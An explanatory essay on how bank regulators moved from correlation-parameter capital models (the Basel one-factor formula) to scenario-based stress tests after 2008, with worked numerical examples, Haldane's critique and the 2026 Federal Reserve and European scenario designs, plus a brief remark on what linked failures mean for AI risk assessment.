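# Bank stress tests after 2008 as a replacement for correlation estimates, and what they offer AI risk assessment

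## Background: two ways to judge whether a bank can survive many losses at once

A bank stress test calculates what would happen to a bank's capital in a hypothetical bad future, usually a deep recession with falling house and share prices. Central banks and bank supervisors made these tests central to regulation after the financial crisis of 2007–09, when many kinds of loans and securities lost value at the same time and several large banks failed or needed rescue. Until then, banks and their regulators had judged the risk of simultaneous losses largely by estimating correlations, or how strongly one loss tends to accompany another. In a stress test, the supervisor instead specifies one coherent scenario and calculates how much each bank would lose in it.

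### Capital, and how a bank runs out of it

A bank borrows from depositors and other creditors and lends most of the money on. Capital is the part of its funding that it does not have to repay, mainly money from shareholders and past profits that the bank has kept. It equals the gap between what the bank owns and what it owes, so every loss on a loan reduces capital by the amount of the loss. *Bank capital and liquidity*, an introduction by Farag, Harland and Nixon (Bank of England, 2013), warns against taking the common phrase "holding capital" to mean that the bank keeps this money in a vault.

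Take a bank that has lent £1 to each of 100 people, and suppose that it raised the money as follows.

| What the bank owns | Amount | Where the money came from | Amount |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 loans of £1 | £100 | Deposits | £92 |
| | | Capital | £8 |
| Total | £100 | Total | £100 |

Some borrowers will default, or fail to repay what they owe. The bank expects five defaults in a year. For simplicity, it recovers nothing from defaulters, pays no interest to depositors and has no running costs. If it charges about 5.3% interest, the 95 borrowers who pay bring in the full £100, and the shareholders lose nothing from the expected defaults. With ten defaults, the bank collects about £94.70 and has £2.70 of capital left after repaying its depositors. With twelve, it has 63 pence left. With thirteen, it collects £91.58, which is less than the £92 it owes depositors, and it is insolvent. Bankers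 call losses above the expected level unexpected losses, and the purpose of capital is to absorb them.

Real banks can fail before their capital is gone. Depositors who doubt that a bank has enough capital may withdraw their money at once, and a bank short of cash then has to sell assets at poor prices, which reduces its remaining capital. So regulators require a margin, which they measure with the CET1 ratio. This is a bank's common equity tier 1 capital divided by its risk-weighted assets. CET1 capital is mainly ordinary shares and retained profits, and it is the first money to absorb any loss. Risk-weighted assets are the sum of the bank's assets, each multiplied by a weight that should reflect its risk. If every loan in the example carried a weight of 100%, the bank's ratio would be 8%. If the bank swapped half the loans for government bonds with a weight of zero, the ratio would double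 to 16% on the same £8 of capital, so errors in the weights can greatly distort the ratio.

Large US banks must have a CET1 ratio of at least 4.5%, plus a buffer of at least 2.5% that depends partly on stress tests. The few banks whose failure would threaten the global financial system must also meet a surcharge. The Federal Reserve's *Large Bank Capital Requirements* (2026) lists total requirements of 7.0% for American Express, 11.5% for JPMorgan Chase and 16.0% for DB USA, Deutsche Bank's US subsidiary. The Bank of England considers a CET1 requirement of around 11% the right benchmark for the British banking system.

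### Why the chance of many losses together matters most

The number of defaults matters to the bank in the example, but not which borrowers default. The bank therefore needs to know the probability that thirteen or more will default in the same year, and the average default rate of 5% is not enough to calculate it.

Suppose first that defaults are independent, so that one does not change the chance of another. The chance of thirteen or more defaults is then about 0.15%, or roughly one year in 700. Now suppose that one year in ten brings a recession, in which each borrower has a 14% chance of defaulting, and that the chance is 4% in the other nine years. The average is still 5%, so each loan is as risky as before and the bank would charge the same interest on it. But the chance of thirteen or more defaults rises to about 6.6%, or one year in fifteen. Nearly all of that risk comes from the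 recession years, when the bank is more likely to fail than to survive.

The 14% in this example is a conditional probability: the probability of one event given that another has occurred. Conditional probabilities supply the general rule for two events happening together:

P(A and B) = P(A) × P(B given A)

The probability that two events both happen equals P(A) × P(B) only when the events are independent. Coval, Jurek and Stafford (2009), in *The Economics of Structured Finance*, show how large the error can be with two bonds that each have a 10% chance of default. The chance that both default is 1% if the defaults are uncorrelated, but 10% if they are perfectly correlated, because then neither bond defaults without the other.

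Correlation puts the strength of such a link on a scale, with 0 for no link and 1 for a perfect one. For two borrowers with the same default probability p, Coval and colleagues give the default correlation as

(P(both default) − p²) / (p × (1 − p))

In the recession example, the probability that any two borrowers both default is 0.34%, compared with 0.25% if defaults were independent. The formula then gives a correlation of about 0.02. This correlation makes the bank's failure about 45 times more likely, but it is small enough that an analyst with only a few years of data could easily mistake it for zero.

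### Common cause and contagion

Linked failures are failures that occur together more often than they would if they were independent. They can arise from a common cause or from contagion. A common cause is one condition that makes several failures more likely at once, like the recession above. Two banks may both fail in a recession without ever having dealt with each other. Contagion is the spread of failure from one institution to another. If Bank A collapses and cannot repay what it borrowed from Bank B, then Bank B can collapse too, even if it was otherwise sound.

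A record that lists only which banks failed in which year may not show whether the failures spread from bank to bank or came from a shock that hit many banks at once, though the two causes need different remedies. Limits on how much banks lend to one another will slow contagion, but they will do nothing about a slump in house prices that hits every mortgage lender.

In practice the two often occur together. *The Concept of Systemic Risk* (2009), a survey of research by the European Central Bank, notes that banks already weakened by a shock to the whole economy are more vulnerable to contagion. It adds a third danger, in which imbalances such as a lending boom build up slowly and hurt many banks at once when they collapse. In the terms used above, this is a common cause that develops inside the financial system rather than outside it.

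*Risk Assessment for Banking Systems* (Elsinger, Lehar and Summer, 2006) studied all Austrian banks, combining standard risk calculations with a map of the loans between them. It found that similarity in what the banks owned was a much larger source of danger than contagion, which was rare but could still wipe out a major part of the banking system. The study covered only one country, before the crisis. During the crisis, according to the ECB, the markets in which banks lend to each other were one of the main places where trouble occurred. A method that deals only with common causes may therefore capture most of the danger in the Austrian data and still miss some of the worst outcomes.

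### The two methods

The first method estimates how strongly losses move together and uses that to calculate how much capital a bank needs. An analyst estimates each borrower's probability of default and the share of each loan that the bank would lose in a default, then adds a correlation parameter, which measures how strongly the losses move together. A loss model, here an equation for the whole portfolio, turns these into a probability for every possible total loss. The analyst finds the loss that should be exceeded in only a small, chosen fraction of years, and the bank needs enough capital to cover it. The Basel Committee on Banking Supervision's *An Explanatory Note on the Basel II IRB Risk Weight Functions* (2005) describes the best-known version. The committee, a group of central banks and supervisors that agrees international standards, assumed that all borrowers depend to some degree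 on a single shared factor, which it likened to the state of the global economy. It set capital at a level that losses should exceed on average once in a thousand years. This method gives the probability of such a loss but doesn't identify its cause, which could be a housing crash, a war or something nobody has thought of.

The second method is to specify a bad scenario and compute the resulting losses. The supervisor describes a joint path of events over two or more years, then uses loss models to estimate each bank's losses and income along that path. In its June 2026 test, the Federal Reserve (2026) assumed that unemployment rises to 10% while house prices fall by 30%, commercial property prices by 39% and share prices by 58%. On these assumptions, the 32 banks in the test would lose nearly $708 billion, and their combined CET1 ratio would fall from 12.8% to a low of 11.2%. Supervisors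 usually do not assign a probability to the scenario.

The second method still requires judgements about which losses occur together. Somebody has to decide that house prices fall by 30% in the same months that share prices fall by 58%, and Dent, Westwood and Segoviano (2016), in *Stress testing of banks*, report that authorities tend to use economic equations to keep such combinations coherent. But these judgements are published as a list of events, which a bank director or a journalist can dispute more easily than a correlation parameter of 0.15. A scenario covers only one possible future, however, while the first method gives some weight, however badly estimated, to every possible number of defaults. Regulators have kept both methods, and Dent and colleagues describe stress tests as a complement to the wider capital rules, not a substitute for them.

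### What changed after 2008

Stress tests are older than the crisis. Dent and colleagues trace them to bank trading desks in the early 1990s, where managers estimated what a repeat of a past shock, such as the 1987 share crash, would do to the securities they held. International rules of 1996 required banks that used their own loss models for trading risk to run such tests across the whole bank. Tests of ordinary lending developed much more slowly, although lending was the largest risk at most banks. The Basel II rules of 2004 called for them, but not every advanced economy had put those rules into force when the crisis began. The International Monetary Fund and the World Bank included stress tests in their reviews of countries' financial systems from 1999, and national central banks followed, mostly with simple exercises that seldom influenced policy. The crisis was far worse than the scenarios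 banks had been using, and their losses far exceeded their estimates.

US regulators changed their approach in early 2009 with the Supervisory Capital Assessment Program (SCAP). The Federal Reserve applied one scenario to all the largest US banks at once, which made the results comparable and showed whether a shock would hurt many banks or only a few. The scenario was markedly worse than the Federal Reserve's forecast for the economy. The Federal Reserve published each bank's results and gave any bank that fell short six months to raise more capital, which the US Treasury was ready to provide if private investors would not. The legal scholar Kathryn Judge, in *Learning from other Domains to Advance AI Evaluation and Testing*, considers the Treasury's support critical to the rigour of the exercise. Regulators hesitate to publicly expose a weak bank unless they can contain the fallout, and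 Congress had already provided $700 billion.

The Federal Reserve, the US central bank, still runs the American test every year, though some of the smaller banks take part only every second year. In the European Union the work is divided. The European Banking Authority (EBA), the EU's agency for bank regulation, runs the test, while the ECB and the European Systemic Risk Board, a body that watches for threats to the financial system as a whole, develop the adverse scenario. The Bank of England, which is both central bank and bank supervisor, tests the major British banks. Their main programmes began as follows:

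- 2009: SCAP in the United States.
- 2009: the first EU-wide test, under the Committee of European Banking Supervisors. The EBA took over in 2011.
- 2011: the Comprehensive Capital Analysis and Review (CCAR), in which the Federal Reserve combined a regular stress test with a review of each bank's plans for its capital, and could object to those plans.
- 2014: the Bank of England's own programme of tests.
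- 2020: the stress capital buffer, the extra capital that a large US bank must have, which the Federal Reserve sets from the fall in the bank's CET1 ratio in the test.

The common equity ratios of the banks in the American test have more than doubled since 2009, according to the Federal Reserve's *Enhanced Transparency and Public Accountability of the Supervisory Stress Test Models* (2025). The tests do not account for all of the increase, because regulators also tightened the ordinary capital requirements in the same period.

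Linked failures also matter for artificial intelligence (AI). An argument that AI will cause a catastrophe usually needs several claims to be true together, and a developer's claim that an AI system is safe often depends on several safeguards not failing together. Multiplying the probabilities as if the parts were independent risks the same mistake as treating a hundred borrowers as independent. Judge wrote about what bank stress tests can teach about testing AI, and how far those lessons apply depends first on how well the tests have worked for banks.

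## How correlation parameters produce a capital figure, and what went wrong

The example of the hundred borrowers allowed for two kinds of year, a recession and a normal one. The Basel II rules of 2004 use the same idea, but let the economy take any value on a continuous scale from boom to slump. Under the rules' internal ratings-based approach, a bank with its supervisor's approval estimates how likely each of its borrowers is to default, then enters the estimate in a formula that the Basel Committee wrote. The committee also set the correlation parameter, and the capital figure is very sensitive to it.

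### The one-factor formula

The formula starts from an idea of the economist Robert Merton, that a company defaults when its assets are worth less than it owes. The mathematician Oldrich Vasicek later extended this from one company to a large portfolio of loans. Let Aᵢ be the change over one year in the value of borrower i's assets, on a scale where the average is zero and the standard deviation is one. Then

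Aᵢ = √ρ × M + √(1 − ρ) × eᵢ

- M is the shared factor, roughly the state of the economy. It is the same for every borrower.
- eᵢ is the private factor, which affects only borrower i: a lost contract, a fire, a fraud.
- ρ is the correlation parameter, between 0 and 1. It measures how much of a borrower's fortune depends on the economy.

M and all the private factors are independent, and each follows the standard normal distribution, the bell curve with mean zero and standard deviation one. The square roots keep the standard deviation of Aᵢ at one for any ρ and make ρ exactly the correlation between any two borrowers' asset values. The correlation between their defaults is much smaller. If two borrowers each have a 1% chance of default, an asset correlation of 0.19 implies a default correlation of only about 0.02, the same figure as in the recession example.

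The function Φ(x) gives the probability that a standard normal variable falls below x, and its inverse, Φ⁻¹, turns a probability back into a value of x. PD is the borrower's average probability of default. A borrower defaults when Aᵢ drops below a threshold, and this happens with probability PD when the threshold is Φ⁻¹(PD). For a PD of 1%, the threshold is −2.33.

Now hold the economy fixed at some value m. The borrower defaults if √ρ × m + √(1 − ρ) × eᵢ is below Φ⁻¹(PD). Only eᵢ is still uncertain, so we can rearrange to find how low it has to be, and the probability of default becomes

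Φ((Φ⁻¹(PD) − √ρ × m) / √(1 − ρ))

The last step is to choose a bad year. The value of M that only one year in 1,000 falls below is −Φ⁻¹(0.999), or −3.09. Putting this in place of m gives the formula at the centre of the Basel II rule:

Default rate in a 1-in-1,000 bad year = Φ((Φ⁻¹(PD) + √ρ × Φ⁻¹(0.999)) / √(1 − ρ))

This probability for one borrower also serves as the default rate for the whole portfolio. Once M is fixed, the borrowers' remaining risks are independent, so they average out across many small loans.

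To get from defaults to capital, the bank multiplies by the share of each loan that it would lose in a default. The Basel Committee on Banking Supervision asks for the share that a bank would lose in a downturn, when the property behind a loan may fetch less than usual. The bank then subtracts the expected loss, which its provisions and income should already cover:

Capital per pound lent = loss share × (bad-year default rate − PD)

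For loans longer than one year, a further adjustment raises the result.

### How much depends on ρ

For loans to companies, the committee made ρ depend on the borrower's PD:

ρ = 0.12 × w + 0.24 × (1 − w), where w = (1 − e^(−50 × PD)) / (1 − e^(−50))

The safest borrowers get a ρ close to 0.24 and the riskiest a ρ close to 0.12. At a PD of 1%, ρ is 0.193. The reasoning is that a weak company is more likely to fail because of its own problems, whereas a strong one will usually fail only in a broad economic downturn. Companies with annual sales below €50 million get a deduction of up to 0.04 from ρ, on the view that small firms also tend to fail for their own reasons. The Basel Committee on Banking Supervision conceded that the evidence on size was not completely conclusive.

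The table applies the formula to loans with a PD of 1%, using the lowest and highest correlations in Basel's range and the one the rule prescribes. The last row assumes £100 million of one-year loans and a loss of 45% on each default.

| | ρ = 0.12 | ρ = 0.193 | ρ = 0.24 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Default rate in a median year | 0.7% | 0.5% | 0.4% |
| In a 1-in-10 bad year | 2.2% | 2.5% | 2.6% |
| In a 1-in-100 bad year | 5.3% | 7.3% | 8.7% |
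| In a 1-in-1,000 bad year | 9.0% | 14.0% | 17.6% |
| Capital required | £3.6m | £5.9m | £7.5m |

From the first column to the last, the default rate in the 1-in-1,000 year nearly doubles and the capital more than doubles. But a bank with ten years of records would have little chance of knowing which column described its loans, because its worst year would probably show a default rate of around 2% or 3% in all three. The portfolio with the most strongly correlated loans has the fewest defaults in a median year, so an analyst who had seen only good years could mistake the riskiest portfolio for the safest.

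The committee had somewhat more data than one bank's records. For companies, it used default histories from supervisors in the G10, a group of large advanced economies. For household loans, it searched for the values of ρ that would make the Basel formula produce roughly the same amounts of capital as large international banks had calculated with their own loss models. It also searched for the values that would reproduce the year-to-year variation in supervisors' records of past losses. The results were 0.15 for mortgages, 0.04 for credit cards and similar revolving credit, and between 0.03 and 0.16 for other household loans. With a PD of 1%, the default rate in the 1-in-1,000 year is then about 11% for mortgages and 4% for credit cards. Part of this calibration was circular. If the banks' loss models understated how closely household defaults were linked, the error passed into the rule meant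 to guard against it, and only the loss records could have revealed the problem.

Supervisors chose a single shared factor for convenience. They wanted the capital for a loan to depend only on that loan, whatever else the bank owned, because working out how each new loan fits into each bank's portfolio would have been too complex for most banks and supervisors. Essentially only a formula with one shared factor meets this requirement. According to the Basel Committee on Banking Supervision, the requirement drove the choice, and the committee did not mean to express a preference for such formulas over others. The formula therefore treats every bank as well diversified. A bank that lends only to property developers in one city needs the same capital as a bank that lends across many industries and countries, if their borrowers have the same PDs, loss shares and maturities. The committee expected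 less diversified banks to deal with the difference themselves, and supervisors to step in if a bank failed to.

### Adding up risks with a correlation matrix

Banks face the same problem on a larger scale when they combine different kinds of risk, such as losses on shares, on bonds and on foreign currencies. The usual tool is a correlation matrix, a table with one correlation parameter for each pair of risks. If L₁, L₂ and L₃ are the losses that the bank could suffer from each risk alone, the combined loss is

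L = √(L₁² + L₂² + L₃² + 2ρ₁₂L₁L₂ + 2ρ₁₃L₁L₃ + 2ρ₂₃L₂L₃)

Suppose the stand-alone losses are 50, 40 and 30, and each correlation is 0.25. The squares add up to 5,000 and the remaining terms to 2,350, so the combined loss is the square root of 7,350, or about 86. If all three losses occur in full at the same time, the bank loses 120. Bankers call the difference of 34 a diversification benefit. The bank holds that much less capital because somebody judged that the three losses would probably not occur at once.

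The square-root rule is exact for losses this severe if the losses follow a joint normal distribution. Under that distribution, extreme losses seldom coincide unless the correlation is very high, so the rule is most doubtful in the conditions that capital is meant for.

This calculation is still part of international bank rules. The Basel Committee's *Standardised approach*, the chapter on trading risk in its current rulebook, prescribes hundreds of risk weights and correlations and tells banks to combine their positions with a square root of this kind. Because correlations may rise or fall in a crisis, banks must do the calculation three times: once with the prescribed correlations, once with all of them multiplied by 1.25 (up to a maximum of 1), and once with a lower set. They then use the largest of the three results.

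The lower set of correlations protects against hedges that fail. Suppose a bank stands to lose 50 if one share falls and 40 if a similar share rises. The two positions partly cancel, so their cross term enters the formula with a minus sign. With a correlation of 0.9 the combined risk is about 22, and with 0.8 it is 30. Assuming a high correlation is therefore cautious when a bank's positions all point the same way, but it can understate the risk when the bank relies on hedges.

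The safety margin is modest. In the example of 50, 40 and 30, multiplying the correlations by 1.25 raises the combined loss from 86 to 89, but if the correlations rose to 0.8 in a crisis, the loss would be 112. The committee was stricter about combining broad classes of risk, such as interest rates, shares and commodities. Banks must add the totals for these classes, as they would add losses within a single scenario, and they get no credit for the chance that some classes will lose little while others lose a lot.

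### Haldane's diagnosis

In February 2009, during the crisis, the Bank of England's executive director for financial stability gave a speech on why these methods had failed, *Why banks failed the stress test* (Haldane, 2009). It began with a remark that Goldman Sachs's finance chief had made in August 2007 about moves of 25 standard deviations on several days in a row. If daily losses follow a normal distribution, a loss of 7.26 standard deviations should occur about once in the age of the universe, so the sensible conclusion was that the loss models were wrong.

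One cause was that banks had fitted their loss models to the years from about 1998 to 2007, which were unusually calm. The standard deviation of British economic growth in that decade was 0.6 percentage points, compared with 2.7 in records going back to 1857. The standard deviation of monthly share returns, the most common measure of risk, showed nothing unusual because it was 4.1% both in that decade and over some three centuries. But the decade lacked extreme months. Haldane used another standard measure of risk for British banks, the loss in their share prices that should be exceeded only one time in ten. When he added the crisis to the data, this loss rose by almost 60% on average.

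The calm years distorted scenarios as well. The Financial Services Authority, then Britain's bank regulator, required banks to simulate a recession of the severity expected once in 25 years. The worst growth figure in the 25 years to 2007 was −1.4%, but the average 1-in-25-year figure since 1857 is −3.8%. A bank that relied on the recent figure would have prepared for a recession less than half as deep as the longer record suggested.

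A second cause was correlation. Haldane measured how much of the movement in four markets (global shares, emerging-market shares, high-yield corporate bonds and commodities) a single common component could explain in each three-month period. The proportion was unstable and jumped in the crisis. Haldane concluded that in times of stress correlations "invariably head towards one". That is a fair description of the risky assets that did the damage, but it is too strong as a general rule, since US government bonds gained value in late 2008 while shares crashed. Few banks had prepared for it. Haldane cited a 2005 survey of major financial firms, which found that only a small minority considered the effects of several shocks on their balance sheets.

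Haldane also recalculated each British bank's risk assuming that other banks were in trouble. This raised the median bank's risk by around 40% and almost doubled it for some banks. Haldane presented the increase as a sign of contagion, but the figures come from share prices, and bank shares also fall together when a recession hurts all banks. The 40% is therefore better read as a measure of linked failures from both contagion and shared shocks such as recessions.

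The third cause was incentives rather than statistics. Some years before the crisis, the Bank of England and the Financial Services Authority held seminars with banks about their stress tests and found that the scenarios were very mild. When officials asked why, one banker replied that nobody had any incentive to run a severe test and show it to management, because in a shock that bad the staff would lose their bonuses and perhaps their jobs, and the government would have to rescue the bank anyway. Haldane observed that the banker turned out to be right.

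Better correlation parameters would not have solved this problem. Switching to scenarios would not have solved it either, because the mild tests at those seminars were already scenarios. Haldane blamed both stress tests and statistical loss models, and suggested that 2008 might be remembered as "the year stress-testing failed". He also criticized the authorities because the tests they had required relied too heavily on the calm decade. When the authorities later asked banks to run a common scenario resembling the crisis, some replied that it would take months, since they ran such exercises only once a year to satisfy Basel II. Haldane concluded that banks were using the tests to manage their regulators rather than their risks. He proposed that the authorities write the scenarios, that all banks run the same ones regularly and publish the results, and that the tests include second-round effects.

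### In defence of the formula

Some of this criticism does not apply to the one-factor formula. The Basel Committee on Banking Supervision describes its result as a "conditional expected loss", meaning the loss to expect on a loan if the shared factor, M, takes one very bad value. Every loan in the bank faces the same value, and the bank adds up the losses. A stress test works in much the same way. The Federal Reserve works out how the loans would perform with unemployment at 10%, and the Basel formula does so with M at −3.09, without specifying the economic events behind that value. In both cases the shared bad conditions link the loans, so no further correlation is needed to add up the losses.

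ρ can be read as a measure of how much a borrower's chance of default rises when the economy turns bad. Stress testers need the same information, because they have to estimate how far defaults rise when unemployment reaches 10%. If their only data come from a calm decade, they can be as wrong as anyone estimating ρ.

Even the jump in correlations is partly what we would expect from a shared factor. Suppose the shared factor normally accounts for a quarter of the variation in asset prices. If its swings become three times as large while the private factors and the sensitivities stay the same, it will account for three quarters, and the measured correlation will rise from 0.25 to 0.75. This supports the idea of a shared factor, but it doesn't justify the numbers banks used. An analyst who measured a correlation of 0.25 and small price swings in quiet months would still have badly underestimated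 the losses in a violent month.

The fault may then lie mainly in the calibration. A bank that estimates a PD of 0.5% from its records of good years, when the true average is 1%, will calculate a default rate of 9.8% in the 1-in-1,000 year instead of 14.0%. It would be short of capital even if Basel's rule for ρ were perfect. The committee expected errors of this kind, and gave them as one reason for choosing a standard as strict as one year in 1,000. It also required banks using the formula to run stress tests on their loans and make sure they would have enough capital afterwards. Many of the banks that failed or needed rescue had never been subject to the formula, because several advanced economies had not yet put Basel II into force when the crisis began.

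Better calibration would have helped a great deal, but a model with a single shared factor would still have allowed only one kind of bad year, which may be mild or severe. A supervisor can write a scenario in which commercial property collapses while the rest of the economy slows only a little, but cannot express it as a value of M. And few bank directors could say whether an M of −3.09 is bad enough, or what such a year would look like.

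### Correlation parameters in the rules of 2026

Bank regulation kept correlation parameters after stress tests were introduced. The Basel Committee's *IRB approach*, the chapter of the current rulebook on internal ratings, still contains the one-factor formula. The committee responded to the crisis partly by raising ρ where the damage was greatest. In 2005, a loan to a bank had the same ρ as a loan to an ordinary company. Now lenders must multiply ρ by 1.25 for loans to regulated financial firms with assets of at least $100 billion, and for loans to unregulated financial firms of any size. At a PD of 1%, this raises ρ from 0.193 to 0.241 and the default rate in the 1-in-1,000 year from 14.0% to 17.6%. On £100 million of one-year loans with the same 45% loss share as before, the capital requirement rises from £5.9 million to £7.5 million.

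The formula also affects stress tests indirectly. The Basel rules multiply the capital requirement by 12.5 to get risk-weighted assets, which are the denominator of the CET1 ratio. For banks that use internal ratings, the CET1 ratio that supervisors test against a recession therefore already depends on ρ.

However, regulators have become less willing to let banks use their own estimates in the formula. In Britain, the Prudential Regulation Authority's *Credit risk* (2024) keeps the internal ratings-based approach, but the authority had proposed restricting its use for shares and for loans to governments, banks and large companies. These borrowers default so rarely that a bank has few cases to base estimates on.

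In March 2026, US regulators proposed going further by abolishing the "advanced approaches", which include the internal-ratings formula. The largest US banks currently calculate their capital requirements with both these approaches and standard weights, and must meet the stricter result, according to *Regulatory Capital* (2026) by the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which supervises national banks. Under the proposal, banks with at least $700 billion in assets would instead use a single set of standardised methods, according to the law firm Orrick (2026). In *Bowman* (2026), a Reuters report of 1 December, Schroeder quoted Michelle Bowman, the Federal Reserve's vice chair for supervision, as expecting a final vote by the end of the year.

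If the rule passes, ρ will disappear from the American capital requirements for ordinary loans. The Federal Reserve's *Proposals to Modernize the Regulatory Capital Framework* (2026) would still let banks use their own loss models for market risk in trading. Banks now measure only the threshold at which the worst cases begin, but they would have to measure the average loss in those cases (the expected shortfall). Banks whose loss models are not good enough would use a standardised approach instead. The international version of that approach is the square-root calculation with its prescribed correlations.

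## How supervisors write a coherent adverse scenario

A stress test has no correlation parameter ρ, but supervisors still have to decide how far unemployment, property prices, share prices and interest rates would move together in a crisis. American supervisors follow the Federal Reserve's *Policy Statement on the Scenario Design Framework for Stress Testing* (2013), which the Federal Reserve's Board revised in 2019 and 2026. Each year the Board writes two scenarios. The baseline roughly follows the average forecast of private economists, and the severely adverse scenario is a deep recession that the banks have to survive. Both give paths for 28 variables over 13 quarters. Sixteen describe the United States, and the other twelve are growth, inflation and the exchange rate in each of the euro area, Britain, Japan and developing Asia.

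### A severe recession as the starting point

The severely adverse scenario has to resemble the severe US recessions since the Second World War. The Federal Reserve Board calls this the recession approach. The Board sets the path of unemployment first, explaining that the main measures of economic activity typically move together in a downturn.

Unemployment in the scenario must rise by 3 to 5 percentage points over six to eight quarters. If that would leave it below 10%, it must in most cases keep rising to at least 10%, which is roughly the average peak of three severe recessions. Unemployment reached 9.0% in 1975, 10.8% in 1982 and 10.0% in 2009.

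The 10% floor on unemployment makes the test harsher in good times. Unemployment was 4.5% at the end of 2025, so the 2026 scenario needed a rise of 5.5 points. If it had been 8%, a rise of 3 points would have been enough. The Federal Reserve (2019) added a similar rule for house prices, which must fall further when they are high relative to incomes. Without such rules, a test would tend to be mildest at the end of a boom, when defaults are rare and forecasts are good but banks make many of their worst loans.

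### Why the Board does not choose scenarios by their probability

In 2013 the Board also considered taking a forecast, estimating the range of outcomes around it, and picking a scenario so bad that only 5% or 1% of outcomes would be worse. This would have brought the stress test closer to the Basel formula and its 1-in-1,000 year.

The Federal Reserve gave several reasons for preferring the recession approach. The approach guarantees a recession of a chosen severity, whereas the 1% outcome could be fairly mild if the forecast was very favorable. A recession is also easier to explain, because people tend to think about economic disasters in absolute terms, such as 10% unemployment, rather than as distances from a forecast. Finally, the 1% outcome depends on an estimate of the uncertainty around the forecast, and that estimate depends on the equations used.

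The last reason is the strongest. Haldane's estimate of the depth of a 1-in-25-year recession in Britain, for example, more than doubled when the data went back to 1857. A supervisor who announces a "1% scenario" based on such estimates claims more precision than the data allow.

But with the recession approach, nobody can say how likely the severely adverse scenario is, so it's unclear whether banks that survive it are safe against a 1-in-50 or a 1-in-500 disaster. History gives only a rough idea. US unemployment has reached 10% in three downturns since the Second World War, in 1982, 2009 and 2020, or about once in 25 years. The whole scenario is rarer, because its 58% fall in share prices within nine months has not happened in any post-war recession.

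### From unemployment to the other variables

The Federal Reserve's *2026 Stress Test Scenarios* (2026) begins with a story in which investors suddenly become unwilling to take risks, and the prices of shares and other risky assets plunge. Households then spend less, companies cut jobs and investment, and property prices collapse. The table shows the main results and how the Board arrived at them. The spread is the interest that companies with a BBB (medium-quality) credit rating pay above the rate on ten-year government bonds.

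| Variable | End of 2025 | Worst or lowest point | When | How the Board set it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unemployment | 4.5% | 10% | Q3 2027 | Rule: at least 10% |
| Total output (real GDP) | | Down 4.6% | Q2 2027 | Equation |
| Inflation | 2.8% | 1.0% | Q4 2026 | Equation |
| Three-month government interest rate | 3.7% | 0.1% | Q2 2026 | Equation |
| Ten-year government bond yield | 4.1% | 2.3% | Q4 2026 | Guide, then equations |
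| House prices | | Down 30% | Q4 2027 | Rule based on incomes |
| Commercial property prices | | Down 39% | Q4 2027 | Chosen from a range of 30–45% |
| Share prices | | Down 58% | Q3 2026 | Guide based on their recent rise |
| BBB spread | 1.0 points | 5.7 points | Q3 2026 | Chosen from a range |

Three standard relationships in economics connect the variables marked "equation". Okun's law links a rise in unemployment to a fall in output. The Phillips curve links weak demand and high unemployment to lower inflation. The Taylor rule then gives the interest rate that a central bank would be expected to set. In its textbook form, the rule is

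Interest rate = 2 + inflation + ½ × (inflation − 2) + ½ × output gap

where the output gap is the percentage by which output exceeds what the economy can normally produce. If inflation is 1% and output is 8% below normal, the rule gives 2 + 1 − ½ − 4, or −1.5%. Since a central bank can hardly push rates far below zero, the rate stops near zero. The Board's version is more elaborate, but it has the same effect in the 2026 scenario, where the three-month rate falls to 0.1% within two quarters and stays there.

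The Board uses what it calls guides to set asset prices and longer-term interest rates in the scenario. Some are close to formulas. For example, share prices must fall further after a year of strong gains, and they rose by 16% in 2025. Other guides give a range from which the Board chooses. In 2026 it generally chose values near the most severe third of each range, which is how it arrived at a 39% fall in commercial property prices. Many of these guides were still proposals at the time. The Board adopted them on 30 September 2026 with few changes, according to 鲍 in *美联储6比1投票通过压力测试改革*, a Chinese news report on the vote.

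The figures for other countries come almost directly from the 2008–09 financial crisis. Output in the euro area, Britain and Japan falls to 7.5% below the baseline, the same as its shortfall in early 2009 from the International Monetary Fund's April 2008 forecast. The dollar gains about 15% against the euro and the pound but loses 1% against the yen, in line with its movements over the same period.

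### Current risks, a market shock and a failed counterparty

A scenario built only from past recessions would miss new dangers. The Policy Statement therefore allows the Board to add "salient risks", meaning features of the current economy that threaten banks more than usual. For example, when working from home emptied many city offices after the pandemic, the Board could test loans on office buildings against an especially large fall in commercial property prices. The Federal Reserve (2026) described its 2026 scenario as a global recession with heightened stress in property and corporate debt.

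The recession develops over two years, but banks that trade securities can lose money in days. Eight of the 32 banks in the 2026 test therefore also faced a "global market shock", a long list of sudden changes in share prices, interest rates, exchange rates, commodity prices and credit spreads. The Board applied these changes to the positions the banks held on 17 October 2025 and counted all the losses in the first quarter of the scenario. It assumed that in a crisis a bank would need about one month to sell or hedge shares and government bonds, and three months for some securities that are harder to sell.

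These eight banks, and two others that mainly look after securities for investors, also had to assume that a counterparty defaults. A counterparty is the other side of a financial contract, such as a hedge fund that has borrowed securities from the bank. Each bank recalculates what its counterparties would owe it after the market shock, then assumes that the one whose failure would cost it the most fails without warning. It can leave out highly rated governments and the main clearing houses, which stand between buyers and sellers.

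The severely adverse scenario is a single economic story for most banks, but trading banks also face a market shock and a counterparty default, which make their test tougher and less coherent. In the recession part of the 2026 scenario, inflation drops and the yield on ten-year government bonds falls by 1.8 points. In the market shock, investors expect high inflation and government bond yields rise sharply, as they did during the oil crisis of the 1970s. A trading bank must absorb the losses from both, although they could hardly happen in the same quarter. The counterparty defaults are also inconsistent with one another. Each bank counts only the loss from its own worst counterparty, but if ten different counterparties failed at once, each failure would damage many banks.

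### The European and British approaches

The European Systemic Risk Board starts by listing the main risks to the EU's financial system, rather than by choosing how deep the recession should be. It then writes a narrative in which those risks materialise. Economists at the ECB and the national central banks turn the narrative into shocks, such as a jump in energy prices or a fall in exports, and use equations to estimate how each country's economy would respond.

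In the narrative for the 2025 test, geopolitical tensions worsen, countries raise trade barriers, and prices of energy and other commodities rise. Confidence falls, and households and companies spend less. By the end of 2027, the EU's output is 6.3% lower than at the start. Supply disruptions raise inflation while output falls, unlike in the American recession. The scenario also gives separate paths for different industries, so a bank that lends to export-dependent manufacturers may do worse than one that lends to shops or schools.

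Starting from a narrative helps supervisors think about risks with few precedents. For example, no post-war recession shows what a broad breakdown of world trade would do to European banks. But the narrative doesn't determine the size of the shocks. "Trade barriers rise" could mean that exports fall by 5% or 25%, and officials have to choose the figure. They also compare the resulting recession with those in earlier tests, so the European and American procedures differ less than their starting points suggest.

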